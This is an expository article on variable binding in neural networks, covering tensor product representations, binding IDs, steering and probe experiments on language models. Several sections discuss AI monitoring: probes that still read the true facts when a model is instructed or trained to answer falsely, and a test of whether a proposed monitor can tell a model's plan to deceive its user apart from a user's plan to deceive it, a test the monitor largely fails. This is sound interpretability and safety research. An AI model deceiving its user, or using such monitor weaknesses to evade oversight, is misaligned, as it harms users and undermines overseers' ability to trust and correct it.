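*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes the tensor product in full. Smolensky had begun this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In the example, the *roles* are the user's mood and the assistant's mood, and the *fillers* are angry and calm. We can keep the four vectors from above.

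To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a table called the *outer product*, or tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. With a slash between the rows:

angry ⊗ user = [0.6, 0.8 / 1.2, 1.6]

calm ⊗ assistant = [1.6, −1.2 / −0.8, 0.6]

Adding the two tables gives a code for the whole situation:

angry user, calm assistant = [2.2, −0.4 / 0.4, 2.2]

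If the moods are swapped, the same steps give [2.0, 1.0 / 1.0, −2.0]. The two situations have different codes, although both use the same four vectors. The rows form an ordinary vector of four numbers when written end to end.

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role. To find the user's mood, take the dot product of each row with the user vector:

2.2 × 0.6 + (−0.4) × 0.8 = 1

0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

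The result is (1, 2), the vector for angry. Doing the same with the assistant vector gives (2, −1), the vector for calm. The user vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the assistant vector, so the first calculation keeps the user's mood and removes the assistant's.

The role vectors do not have to be perpendicular. Suppose they are (1, 0) for the user and (0.6, 0.8) for the assistant, which have a dot product of 0.6. The code is then [2.2, 1.6 / 1.4, −0.8], and reading it with the user vector gives (2.2, 1.4), which is angry plus 0.6 times calm. To recover angry alone, we read with (1, −0.75) instead, which has a dot product of 1 with the user's role vector and 0 with the assistant's. This gives exactly (1, 2). Such an *unbinding vector* exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

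A space of n dimensions has room for only n independent role vectors. Smolensky stresses that beyond that number, recovery becomes gradually less accurate instead of failing at a fixed limit. The scheme also handles nesting, as in "the user thinks the assistant is angry", by multiplying more than two vectors together, but the product grows quickly with each added vector. Three vectors of 100 numbers each have a product of a million numbers.

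### What the algebra implies for steering

The overlap between two bindings follows a simple rule:

(f ⊗ r) · (f' ⊗ r') = (f · f')(r · r')

Each entry of the table f ⊗ r is one number from the filler f times one number from the role r. So if you multiply the matching entries of two such tables and add up the results, you get the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles.

Now suppose a researcher computes an anger direction by difference in means, from conversations in which only the user's mood varies. The assistant's part cancels in the subtraction, which leaves (angry − calm) ⊗ user. Call the first factor f, and scale f and the role vectors to length 1. Steering adds α(f ⊗ user) to the activation. By the rule, the reading for an angry user rises by α, and the reading for an angry assistant rises by α times the overlap between the two roles. With α = 4:

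| Overlap between the role vectors | Change in the user's anger | Change in the assistant's anger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +4 | +2 |
| 1 | +4 | +4 |

These figures illustrate the algebra and are not measurements of any model. With an overlap of 0, a vector learned from angry users has no effect on the assistant. With an overlap of 1, it transfers completely, but the two roles then have the same vector, so the code cannot distinguish an angry user from an angry assistant. If a model represents who is angry, its role vectors must differ, and under these assumptions some of the steering effect is lost when the vector is applied to the other role. Smolensky described the same trade-off in learning in his first short account of the method. Similar role vectors let a network apply what it learns about one role to another, but the bindings stay separate only if the roles are not too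 similar.

A researcher might instead compute the direction from a mixture of conversations, half with an angry user and half with an angry assistant. The average is f ⊗ (user + assistant)/2. If the role vectors are perpendicular, adding this average with α = 4 raises both anger readings by 2. The average is a blend of two specific anger vectors, though it would look like a general one in tests. Subtracting it could not calm the assistant without also calming the user.

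Two assumptions in this derivation may fail in a real network. The first is that later layers read the assistant's anger along f ⊗ assistant. If they use an unbinding vector instead, an overlap of 0.5 causes no spillover, because the unbinding vector for the assistant is perpendicular to the user's role vector. The second is that the activation contains the table of products unchanged. The versions that researchers fit to real networks pass the table through a linear map first, which can change the angles between vectors. For example, a map that adds the second number to the first turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. It is safer to compute the concept's direction separately in each role, compare the two directions in the model's activations, and test how each affects the model's output.

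### Do trained networks fit the scheme?

In 1990 Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of the day could teach a network to represent sentences. If they ever could, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how the network did it, and he expected that to require an analysis like his. McCoy, Smolensky and two co-authors made the first broad attempt at such an analysis in 2019. They fitted tensor products to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running vector. A 2020 follow-up edited single parts of such vectors and changed what the networks did.

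McCoy and colleagues have now extended the method, which they call DISCOVER, to large language models. The researcher first decides what the fillers and roles might be. A computer then searches for filler vectors f, role vectors r, a matrix W and a constant vector b that make this formula match the network's activations as closely as possible:

activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Finally, the researcher replaces the network's activations with the formula's vectors and checks whether the output is still correct. The search optimizes only for matching activations, not directly for correct output.

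The team began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. It used four network designs, including a recurrent network and a transformer, and trained ten copies of each on each task. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the substituted vectors produced the right output more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the fit was poor. The plain sum worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, so how well it fits depends on what information the network needs for the task.

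McCoy and colleagues examined the activation for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. A separately trained decoder could reconstruct a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" from that activation alone, and it did just as well from the tensor product version. With more varied sentences, it did better from the tensor product version than from the real activation. For the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the tensor product versions and 71% from the real activations. The team suggests that the real activations follow the structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the decoder is a separate network, so its results cannot establish how the language model itself uses the full stop's activation.

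They therefore tested GPT-OSS directly on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the model's activations at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied between examples. The model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on every task. The best-fitting roles combined an earlier word's position with the position of the word currently being processed. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation for "poet" would thus hold bindings for both "spy" and "poet".

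Zhang and McCoy report how much of the variation in the activations such a formula explains (R²). For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", R² was 0.90 to 0.94 in three embedding models, which are trained to summarize a text in one vector, but only 0.64 to 0.74 at the full stop in three language models. These sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the unexplained 26 to 36% presumably depends on particular combinations of words. A sum of separate bindings cannot capture that, and neither could a steering vector that is the same in every sentence.

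The same formula explains why linear probes work. Zhang and McCoy derived probes from it by unbinding instead of training, and most were nearly as accurate as trained ones. Their subject and object probes use the same occupation vectors and differ only in the role they unbind. Two probes that look like unrelated directions may therefore be built partly from the same vectors.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a similarly compact structure in OthelloGPT, the model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes can read the board from its activations using 192 directions, one for each of 64 squares in each of three states: empty, mine or yours. Lee and colleagues replaced these directions with a vector of 52 numbers for each square, a vector of two numbers for each state, and a learned map from the activation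 to a table of products. Both kinds of probe were 99% accurate, but the new one had only 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to about the same size with a standard method gave only 85% accuracy.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A formula can fit a network well even when the network has no shared parts. McCoy and colleagues showed this with a network whose structure they knew. Its encoder gave every letter-position pair its own random vector, so "A in first place" had nothing in common with "A in second place". DISCOVER still fitted the network well, because if the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can act as a lookup table that holds an arbitrary vector for each pair.

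Lee and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. Their tensor product probe was 99% accurate on those too. But the vectors it learned for the squares reflected the board's layout better with the real activations. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among those vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than with the random sums. This is some evidence of structure in the model, but Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours.

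Even a fit that is not a lookup table does not show exactly how the network binds fillers to roles. Researchers have proposed several other ways to bind vectors, and according to McCoy and colleagues, all the major ones are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. They accept this ambiguity because their claim is only about what the schemes share, which is multiplying fillers with roles and adding the results.

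Holding out some pairs is a better test. The researcher fits the formula to examples in which, say, the letter C never comes third, then tries it on lists where C does come third. A lookup table has no entry for that pair. McCoy and colleagues found that the fit failed completely on the network with random codes but mostly succeeded on trained networks. They compared it with a guesser who knows which letters are unplaced but not where they go. With n letters unplaced, the guesser has a 1 in n! chance of being right (1 in 6 for three letters). When an example had several unseen pairs, the fits to GPT-OSS beat this guesser by a wide margin on every task except arithmetic.

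Some fits handled unseen pairs without a penalty on using more dimensions than the formula needs, including those for all three sentence-rewriting tasks in GPT-OSS. Others needed the penalty. On examples with five unseen pairs, fits to the full-stop activations of three language models scored 0% without it and 86–90% with it. Without it, the search had apparently settled on a lookup table. The penalty alone does not seem to explain the success, since no setting of the formula could predict truly random codes.

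Zhang and McCoy obtained similar results with embedding models. They kept seven occupations out of the subject position and seven others out of the object position while fitting. R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with at least one unseen pairing and 0.97 on the rest.

If these results hold for moods as well as occupations, the code for an angry assistant should be predictable from the codes for an angry user and a calm assistant. The two kinds of anger may still have different directions. If the role vectors are perpendicular, a researcher who knows them can calculate one anger direction exactly from the other, but adding one to the model's activations will not change the component along the other. An ordinary steering vector can therefore fail to transfer between roles even in a perfectly systematic model.

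### Edits that change the answer

Researchers can find out whether a model uses the structure only by changing one part of the structure and observing the model's own output. Replacing all of GPT-OSS's activations at once was an intervention, but it showed only that the imitations preserve enough information for the task. The probes, R² values and held-out fits are not causal evidence. The edits to the full-stop activations of the seven language models aren't either, because the separate decoder produced the answers.

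The most informative causal results come from McCoy and colleagues, who edited single bindings in GPT-OSS. To change a filler, they subtracted the formula's vector for the old binding and added its vector for the new one. For example, when the model read −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, edits to which function the program called worked 95% of the time, and edits to which list it applied the function to worked 96% of the time.

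They could also keep the filler and change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject:

h' = h − W(polite ⊗ object's adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject's adjective)

The model then behaved as if its input had described polite economists. In the tense-changing task, moving an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time, compared with 89% for a phrase such as "near the famous runner" and 96% for a relative clause. The average success rate across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model approximates a system of symbols without implementing one exactly.

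Zhang and McCoy's causal test is narrower. They gave three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the models should complete with "linguist". *Activation patching*, a standard technique, copies an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the model's answer changes to match. Zhang and McCoy used their formula to calculate how a different subject would change the activation, instead of running the model on a second prompt. Across layers and token positions, the results had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary patching. But they only swapped one subject for another. A list with one unrelated vector for each subject would also pass, so the test reveals little about whether the vectors for subjects and objects share parts.

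Lee and colleagues changed the state of one or more squares in OthelloGPT's activations and compared the moves it then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The errors fell to nearly zero, even after several changes at once. For each test position, they searched over ten strengths per change, which made the test easier to pass. Edits with the ordinary linear probes did about equally well, so the experiment confirms that the directions affect the model's predictions but cannot show that the model builds them from shared parts.

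It does provide a small test of whether spillover is a problem. The learned vectors for nearby squares overlap more than those for distant ones, so by the rule for overlaps, changing one square should also shift the probe's readings for its neighbours. Because the predicted moves contained so few errors, this spillover was evidently too small to matter in this model.

Two follow-up tests on GPT-OSS suggest that changing a role is harder than changing a filler. The main edits altered the activations of a word and of the later words that carried information about it. When McCoy and colleagues altered only the word itself, changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less often. Information about roles appears to be spread across many token positions, more so than information about a word's identity. A developer who wants to shift an attribute from one person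 to another may therefore have to change much of the sentence's representation.

In the other test, McCoy and colleagues swapped edits between two sentences with different structures, "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian" and "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. Edits calculated for one sentence almost never worked in the other. Across all the sentence types they tried, edits succeeded 94–100% of the time in the structure they were made for and 0–61% of the time in the other. The edits therefore reflect grammatical roles and not just word order, but each one depends on the sentence structure it was made for, even when the word and its two positions are the same.

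All these edits used short, uniform prompts in which the researchers already knew every role. McCoy and colleagues also ran their edits separately from their held-out test, using fits that had seen the full range of pairs. A closer test for steering would be to calculate the vector for a pair the fit had never seen, such as an angry assistant, add it to the model's activations, and check whether the assistant becomes angry while the user stays calm.

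## Do language models attach attributes to the right entities?

Language models usually attach attributes to the right entities when the text is short and simple. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short passages about two people and asked which city each person lived in. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model was right at least 99% of the time. It cannot have learned during training that this Bob lives in Bangkok, so it must record the pairing in its activations as it processes the passage.

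### Labels shared by a person and an attribute

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each person and the matching country the same internal label, which they call a *binding ID*. Alice and France get label 0 because they form the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. Other names and countries in the same positions would get the same labels. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

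Researchers can test this by moving activations between texts. Suppose another text begins with Carol, who lives in Peru. If a researcher replaces the activations for "France" with those for "Peru", the model should place Alice in Lima, because Peru came first in its own text and so also has label 0. Such swaps worked as predicted and didn't change the answers about Bob. When Feng and Steinhardt moved in activations for both a person and a country, the model linked that person to that country. When asked about Alice, it then gave roughly equal probabilities to all the options.

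They also altered the model's position information as if Alice and Bob had swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching each name with the nearest country.

The labels appear to work by addition:

activation for France = France + label 0

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between label 1 and label 0 as a difference in means over many texts. They added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the formula is right, this should make the two people swap countries. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they also swapped the people's labels, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, which would not have happened if the edits had merely damaged the activations. Random vectors had almost no effect.

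Unlike in the example of the angry user and the calm assistant, addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so Alice's label and Bob's label never mix. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that this kind of binding depends on having separate activations. An activation that has to represent a whole sentence, like the one at the full stop, needs something closer to Smolensky's tensor products.

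In principle, this formula means steering could change one entity's attribute without changing another's. If the activation for "calm" is the sum of a calmness vector and a label, the calmness vector is the same whoever is calm. Replacing it with an anger vector at one word, while keeping the label, should make only the person with that label angry. Feng and Steinhardt did not test moods, but they found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and label vectors from one task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different method.

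### Order of mention

The labels seem to consist largely of a running count. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as one that starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The study looked for the directions along which the activations for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one of these directions sorted the boxes by order of mention.

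They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps and asked what the box contained. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map". But after three steps it answered "map" again instead of "coat", the fourth object, and after four it answered "string", the fifth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many lists, the fourth object was still the most common answer after three steps.

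This is compatible with the earlier result on position, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them, when the activations already contained any information about order.

By 2025 the usual explanation was that a model finds the person's position in the list and then retrieves what is at that position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this holds only for short lists and the two ends of long ones. Their experiment used pairs of texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on the second text, copied the activation at its last token into the run on the first text, and checked how the model then answered the first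 question.

The model's answer shows what the copied activation contained. If it held Ann's place in the list, the answer should be "jam", which is second in the first text. If it held Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves there. If it held a direct pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these three possibilities the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

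Language models need the pointer because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the model computes the activation for "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so this activation cannot contain the word "tea". The model must retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

In lists of 20 groups, a group's position determined the model's answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model relied more on names and pointers, and many of its remaining answers came from groups near the right one. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the probabilities of the models' answers with 95% agreement.

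An edit that changes only an entity's place in the order may therefore work with two people and fail with twenty, because the name and the pointer still lead to the old answer. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that the part of activation space from which it reads bindings shifts between contexts in a consistent pattern. Editing bindings in arbitrary text would probably require correcting for that shift.

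### Reading the bindings when the answers mislead

A model can correctly represent who has which attribute and still give a wrong answer. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that read the representation directly and output statements such as "Greg works as a nurse". They used a 13-billion-parameter model and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

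The method first uses ordinary linear probes to find the names, countries, occupations and foods in the text. It then scores how similar the binding information in each attribute's activation is to that in each name's activation, and assigns the attribute to the name with the highest score.

To locate the binding information, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two people's labels. They then searched for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to an attribute, that together had the largest effect on the model's answers. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough, whereas probes using 50 random dimensions never got all six facts about a text right.

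They computed the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories, Spanish translations and three situations in which the model's answers are misleading. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right.

| Text and condition | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% |
| English stories | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, model told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
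| English stories, model told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories, model told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% | 9% |

Under normal conditions, asking the model works better than using probes. But the instruction "Always answer the opposite" makes the model's answers much less accurate and barely affects the probes. A model that follows this instruction is not really deceiving anyone, so the result mainly shows that probes can still read the facts when the model says something else.

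The model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish is a harder test, because the training changed its weights and could have changed its representations too. The probes got all six facts right in only 9% of these stories. A measure that gives partial credit divides the number of correct statements by the number of distinct statements in the probe's output and the true list combined, so five correct statements and one wrong one score 5/7, or 71%. The probes averaged 68% on this measure, compared with 78% before the training, so most of the information had survived.

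Feng and colleagues tested the remaining misleading condition, gender bias, by describing two people whose genders either matched or contradicted the stereotypes for their occupations, then asking the model for each person's gender. The probes were biased, but less so than the model's answers. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect the bindings as well as the answers, so a monitor that reads the bindings would still be partly biased.

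The probes are also limited because they infer the relation from the type of attribute, so a country always means that the person lives there. They would presumably produce the same output for "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg has never been to Italy." When the text mentioned three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping activations within the same 50 dimensions did exchange their attributes.

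### Roles that any word can fill

Names and countries are familiar words, and a model could have learned separate associations for many of them. Yang and colleagues ruled this out by using arbitrary tokens. Their prompts gave examples such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe". These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "ks", whereas it would be "ixe" if they followed ABB. Llama-3.1-70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

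Yang and colleagues traced the computation to three groups of *attention heads*, the units within an attention step that copy information between token positions:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens of an example and record whether its last token plays role A or role B.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that plays this role in the unfinished sequence.

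To separate roles from tokens, one experiment used pairs of prompts in which each example ended in the same token but followed a different rule. Copying the outputs of the relevant heads from the first prompt into the second pushed the model towards the answer for the first prompt's rule. Removing these heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing other heads had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed.

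The roles are nearly independent of the words that fill them. A decoder trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens, though the heads' outputs also retained some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models run a symbolic process or approximate one. They found the same three stages in letter and word analogies, and in all the model families they tested except GPT-2, whose models also did poorly on the task.

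They found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce *function vectors*. Adding a function vector to a model's activations steers the model to carry out a task, such as giving antonyms. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, added such vectors to prompts that contained no examples and raised accuracy to as much as 86%. If the three-stage account is right, the added vector supplies the role and the retrieval heads find the token that plays it, so one vector can pick out the right item in any sequence without containing information about that item.

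### What training produces reusable roles?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such roles appear. Each prompt had one example and an unfinished sequence. The right answer after "k m k p r" is "p", because the example "k m k" follows the pattern ABA, and the right answer after "k m m p r" is "r", because "k m m" follows ABB.

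Their main test is a role swap at the third token, the first point at which the two rules differ. They averaged the activations there over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. For an ABA prompt, they then computed

h' = h − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

at every layer, and did the reverse for ABB prompts. This is steering with a difference in means. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. The test prompts used fresh tokens, so a high flip rate means that one vector changes the role whatever word fills it.

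| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% with all tied | 98% with none tied |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

The result in the first row is the least surprising because networks trained on few examples memorized them and failed on new prompts, so they had no general rule for a vector to change.

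Networks trained on tied tokens all scored near the ceiling on ordinary test prompts, but a shortcut could produce those scores. If "k" and "p" only ever play role A in training, and "m" and "r" only ever play role B, a network does not need to compare the tokens of the example. It can recognize the third token as an A token and output the A token from the unfinished sequence. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles at test time. Fully tied networks failed the reversed test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed it with larger vocabularies, so a larger vocabulary can make up for tying each token to one role.

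Two networks can therefore perform equally well on ordinary tests even though a role vector works in only one of them. Longer training can also change whether a role vector works. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task with a shortcut, and their flip rates rose sharply only long after they had reached high accuracy.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb altered three features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 100% for two of the altered designs and about 90% for the other. They then trained a plain *multilayer perceptron*, a stack of layers that has no attention and receives all the tokens as one long vector. It reached 100% in all five runs, and its flip rate fell in the same way when they tied tokens to roles. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000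 for the transformer.

In these experiments, whether the same network became systematic depended on how varied its training was. Fodor and Pylyshyn might ask why, in that case, there are no unsystematic minds. A connectionist could answer that everyone grows up with experience more varied than 50 tokens and two rules.

However, the task has only two rules and two possible answers, so the role vector only has to change one binary choice. A model needs far more than that to represent who thanked whom in a sentence. The trained transformers also had the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The transformers instead applied the rule by rotating the activations, and it is unknown how the multilayer perceptron does this.

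Li and Webb repeated the test with binding IDs, using sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall". Both designs reached a flip rate of 100%. The rate fell to 44% when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. Ordinary language resembles the condition with fixed roles, since "Alice" is almost never used as an attribute or "tall" as a person's name. Large language models still have clear binding IDs, perhaps because their training text varies so much in other ways.

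### Who deceives whom

The bindings that matter most for safety are often between people and actions. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but only the first should alarm a developer. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether one proposed monitoring method can distinguish such cases.

The method reads a small part of the residual stream that Gurnee and colleagues called a *workspace* earlier in 2026. The workspace is made up of directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word, and it accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations. A monitor can list the words whose directions are most active, but the list doesn't show how those words relate to each other.

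Dawlah and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Either person could be the one acting or the one acted on, and word order varied independently of these roles. They used linear probes to identify the roles from the activation at the end of the sentence. Probes on the whole activation were 98–99% accurate. Probes on the workspace alone were 57–59% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 59–64% for probes on a random part of the activation with the same number of dimensions.

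So the roles were recoverable from all three models, but hardly from the part that the monitor reads. More flexible probes did not help.

The high scores are limited as evidence for reusable parts because the probes had already seen the same pair of people in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance, even with the whole activation. They attribute this to how the probes were set up. At the token for the person, accuracy on a new pair was 59–64%. The activations clearly contain the roles, but these results are only weak evidence for a single role direction that works for everyone.

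Deleting parts of the workspace had different effects in different models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the workspace's ten most active directions at the person's token cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on comparison questions stayed at 92%. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same deletion did not specifically reduce accuracy on role questions. In Gemma-3-12B, deletion at the person's token reduced accuracy on both kinds of question, so the test could not isolate an effect on roles. The workspace may contribute to binding in some models even though probes cannot read roles from it.

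### Steering one person among several

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to steer roles. Theirs is probably the closest existing test of steering with two people in the text. For each person, they computed a direction that makes the model more likely to name that person as the one who acted. In Gemma-3-12B, steering along this direction raised the log-odds of that answer by 0.94, steering the opposite way lowered them by 0.99, and steering along a random direction had almost no effect.

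The model could give this answer because the push changes who it represents as having acted, or because the push simply makes the word "doctor" a more likely answer. In the first case, a push towards the doctor should have a larger effect when the doctor was the patient than when the doctor was already treating someone, so the difference between the model's answers to the two sentences should shrink. It did not shrink more than it did when the researchers used the direction for a person who was not in the sentence. As far as this test shows, the push favoured the doctor as an answer whether the doctor gave or received the treatment.

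The edits failed to change the binding, but this result is inconclusive because they may have been too weak. To check, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the workspace components for the two people, which should have made the model name one person instead of the other. The probability of the other person rose by less than half a percentage point in every model, while the researchers had required a rise of at least five points.

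Other experiments did change the intended entity. Feng and Steinhardt swapped two people's countries, Dai and colleagues changed the contents of the first box, and McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from one noun to another. But all these experiments edited the binding or a specific filler at chosen tokens, in short texts with a known structure. A brief literature search turned up no adequate experiment that adds an ordinary concept vector, such as one for anger or honesty, to a text about several people and then measures the change for each person.

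The work on binding suggests that adding a calmness vector at every token of the bedtime story should make both the grandmother and the frightened child calmer, or perhaps only change the tone. Adding the vector only at the words that describe the child should affect mainly the child, unless later tokens have already copied the old description. A researcher could compare the two edits by asking the model about both characters after each one, then repeat the test with the characters in the opposite order and with a third person added.

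## Must a system that handles new combinations store concepts as separate directions?

A system that handles new combinations must store concepts as separate directions only under fairly strict conditions. Suppose linear probes have to learn some concepts from a few combinations and then give the same answers on all other combinations, whichever few they learned from. The vectors they read must then be sums of one part per concept, and different concepts must vary along perpendicular directions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* and test it on image models. Most other evidence for concept directions comes from looking inside trained networks, whereas this argument starts from what a network can do. The conditions matter a lot, because Gödel's numbering is perfectly systematic but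 combines its parts by multiplying them.

### The theorem

Models such as CLIP turn a picture into an *embedding*, a single vector that summarizes it. Suppose every picture has k concepts, such as the animal and the place, and each concept has n possible values. There are then n^k combinations, usually far more than a training set contains. Uselis and colleagues keep the image model fixed, train linear probes on the embeddings of some combinations, and set three requirements:

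- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some vector that the probes would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

The proof covers two kinds of training set for k concepts that each have two values. The first is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of all possible combinations. The second has only k + 1 combinations, a starting one and k others that each change one concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the training sets contain 513 or 11 of them.

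If a model meets all three requirements, the embedding z of every picture has the form

z = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k

where u_i depends only on the value of concept i. The difference between the two possible vectors for one concept is also perpendicular to the corresponding difference for any other concept. Twenty vectors are then enough to produce all 1,024 embeddings. The converse holds too: in the same setting, any model with this geometry meets the requirements.

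### Four photographs

The result depends on how the probes learn. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, standard training moves the probe towards the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. This boundary cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half at a right angle.

Suppose a model represents two concepts, animal (cat or dog) and location (indoors or outdoors), in an embedding of two numbers. Its training set contains three of the four combinations. The table shows three ways the model might arrange the combinations.

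| Photograph | Rectangle | Slanted | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Cat outdoors | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Dog outdoors | (4, 2) | (7, 2) | (4.4, 2) |

In the rectangle, changing cat to dog always adds (4, 0), and going outdoors always adds the perpendicular vector (0, 2). Whichever photograph is missing from training, the boundary between cats and dogs is the vertical line at 2, so the probe classifies the missing photograph correctly.

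The slanted arrangement is also a perfect sum, because going outdoors always adds (3, 2). But this shift is not perpendicular to the shift from cat to dog, which is (4, 0). If the indoor dog is missing from training, the nearest cat to the remaining dog is the outdoor cat, at (3, 2). The boundary falls halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 5. The indoor dog's first coordinate is 4, so the probe classifies it as a cat.

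The uneven arrangement is not additive, because changing cat to dog adds 4 indoors and 4.4 outdoors. Probes trained on any three of the photographs still classify the fourth correctly. The arrangement fails only on stability, because the boundary between cats and dogs is at 2 when the dog outdoors is left out of training and at 2.2 when the dog indoors is left out. Exact additivity therefore depends on exact stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization. A real model that handles every new combination correctly could still have concept vectors that change somewhat from one combination to the next.

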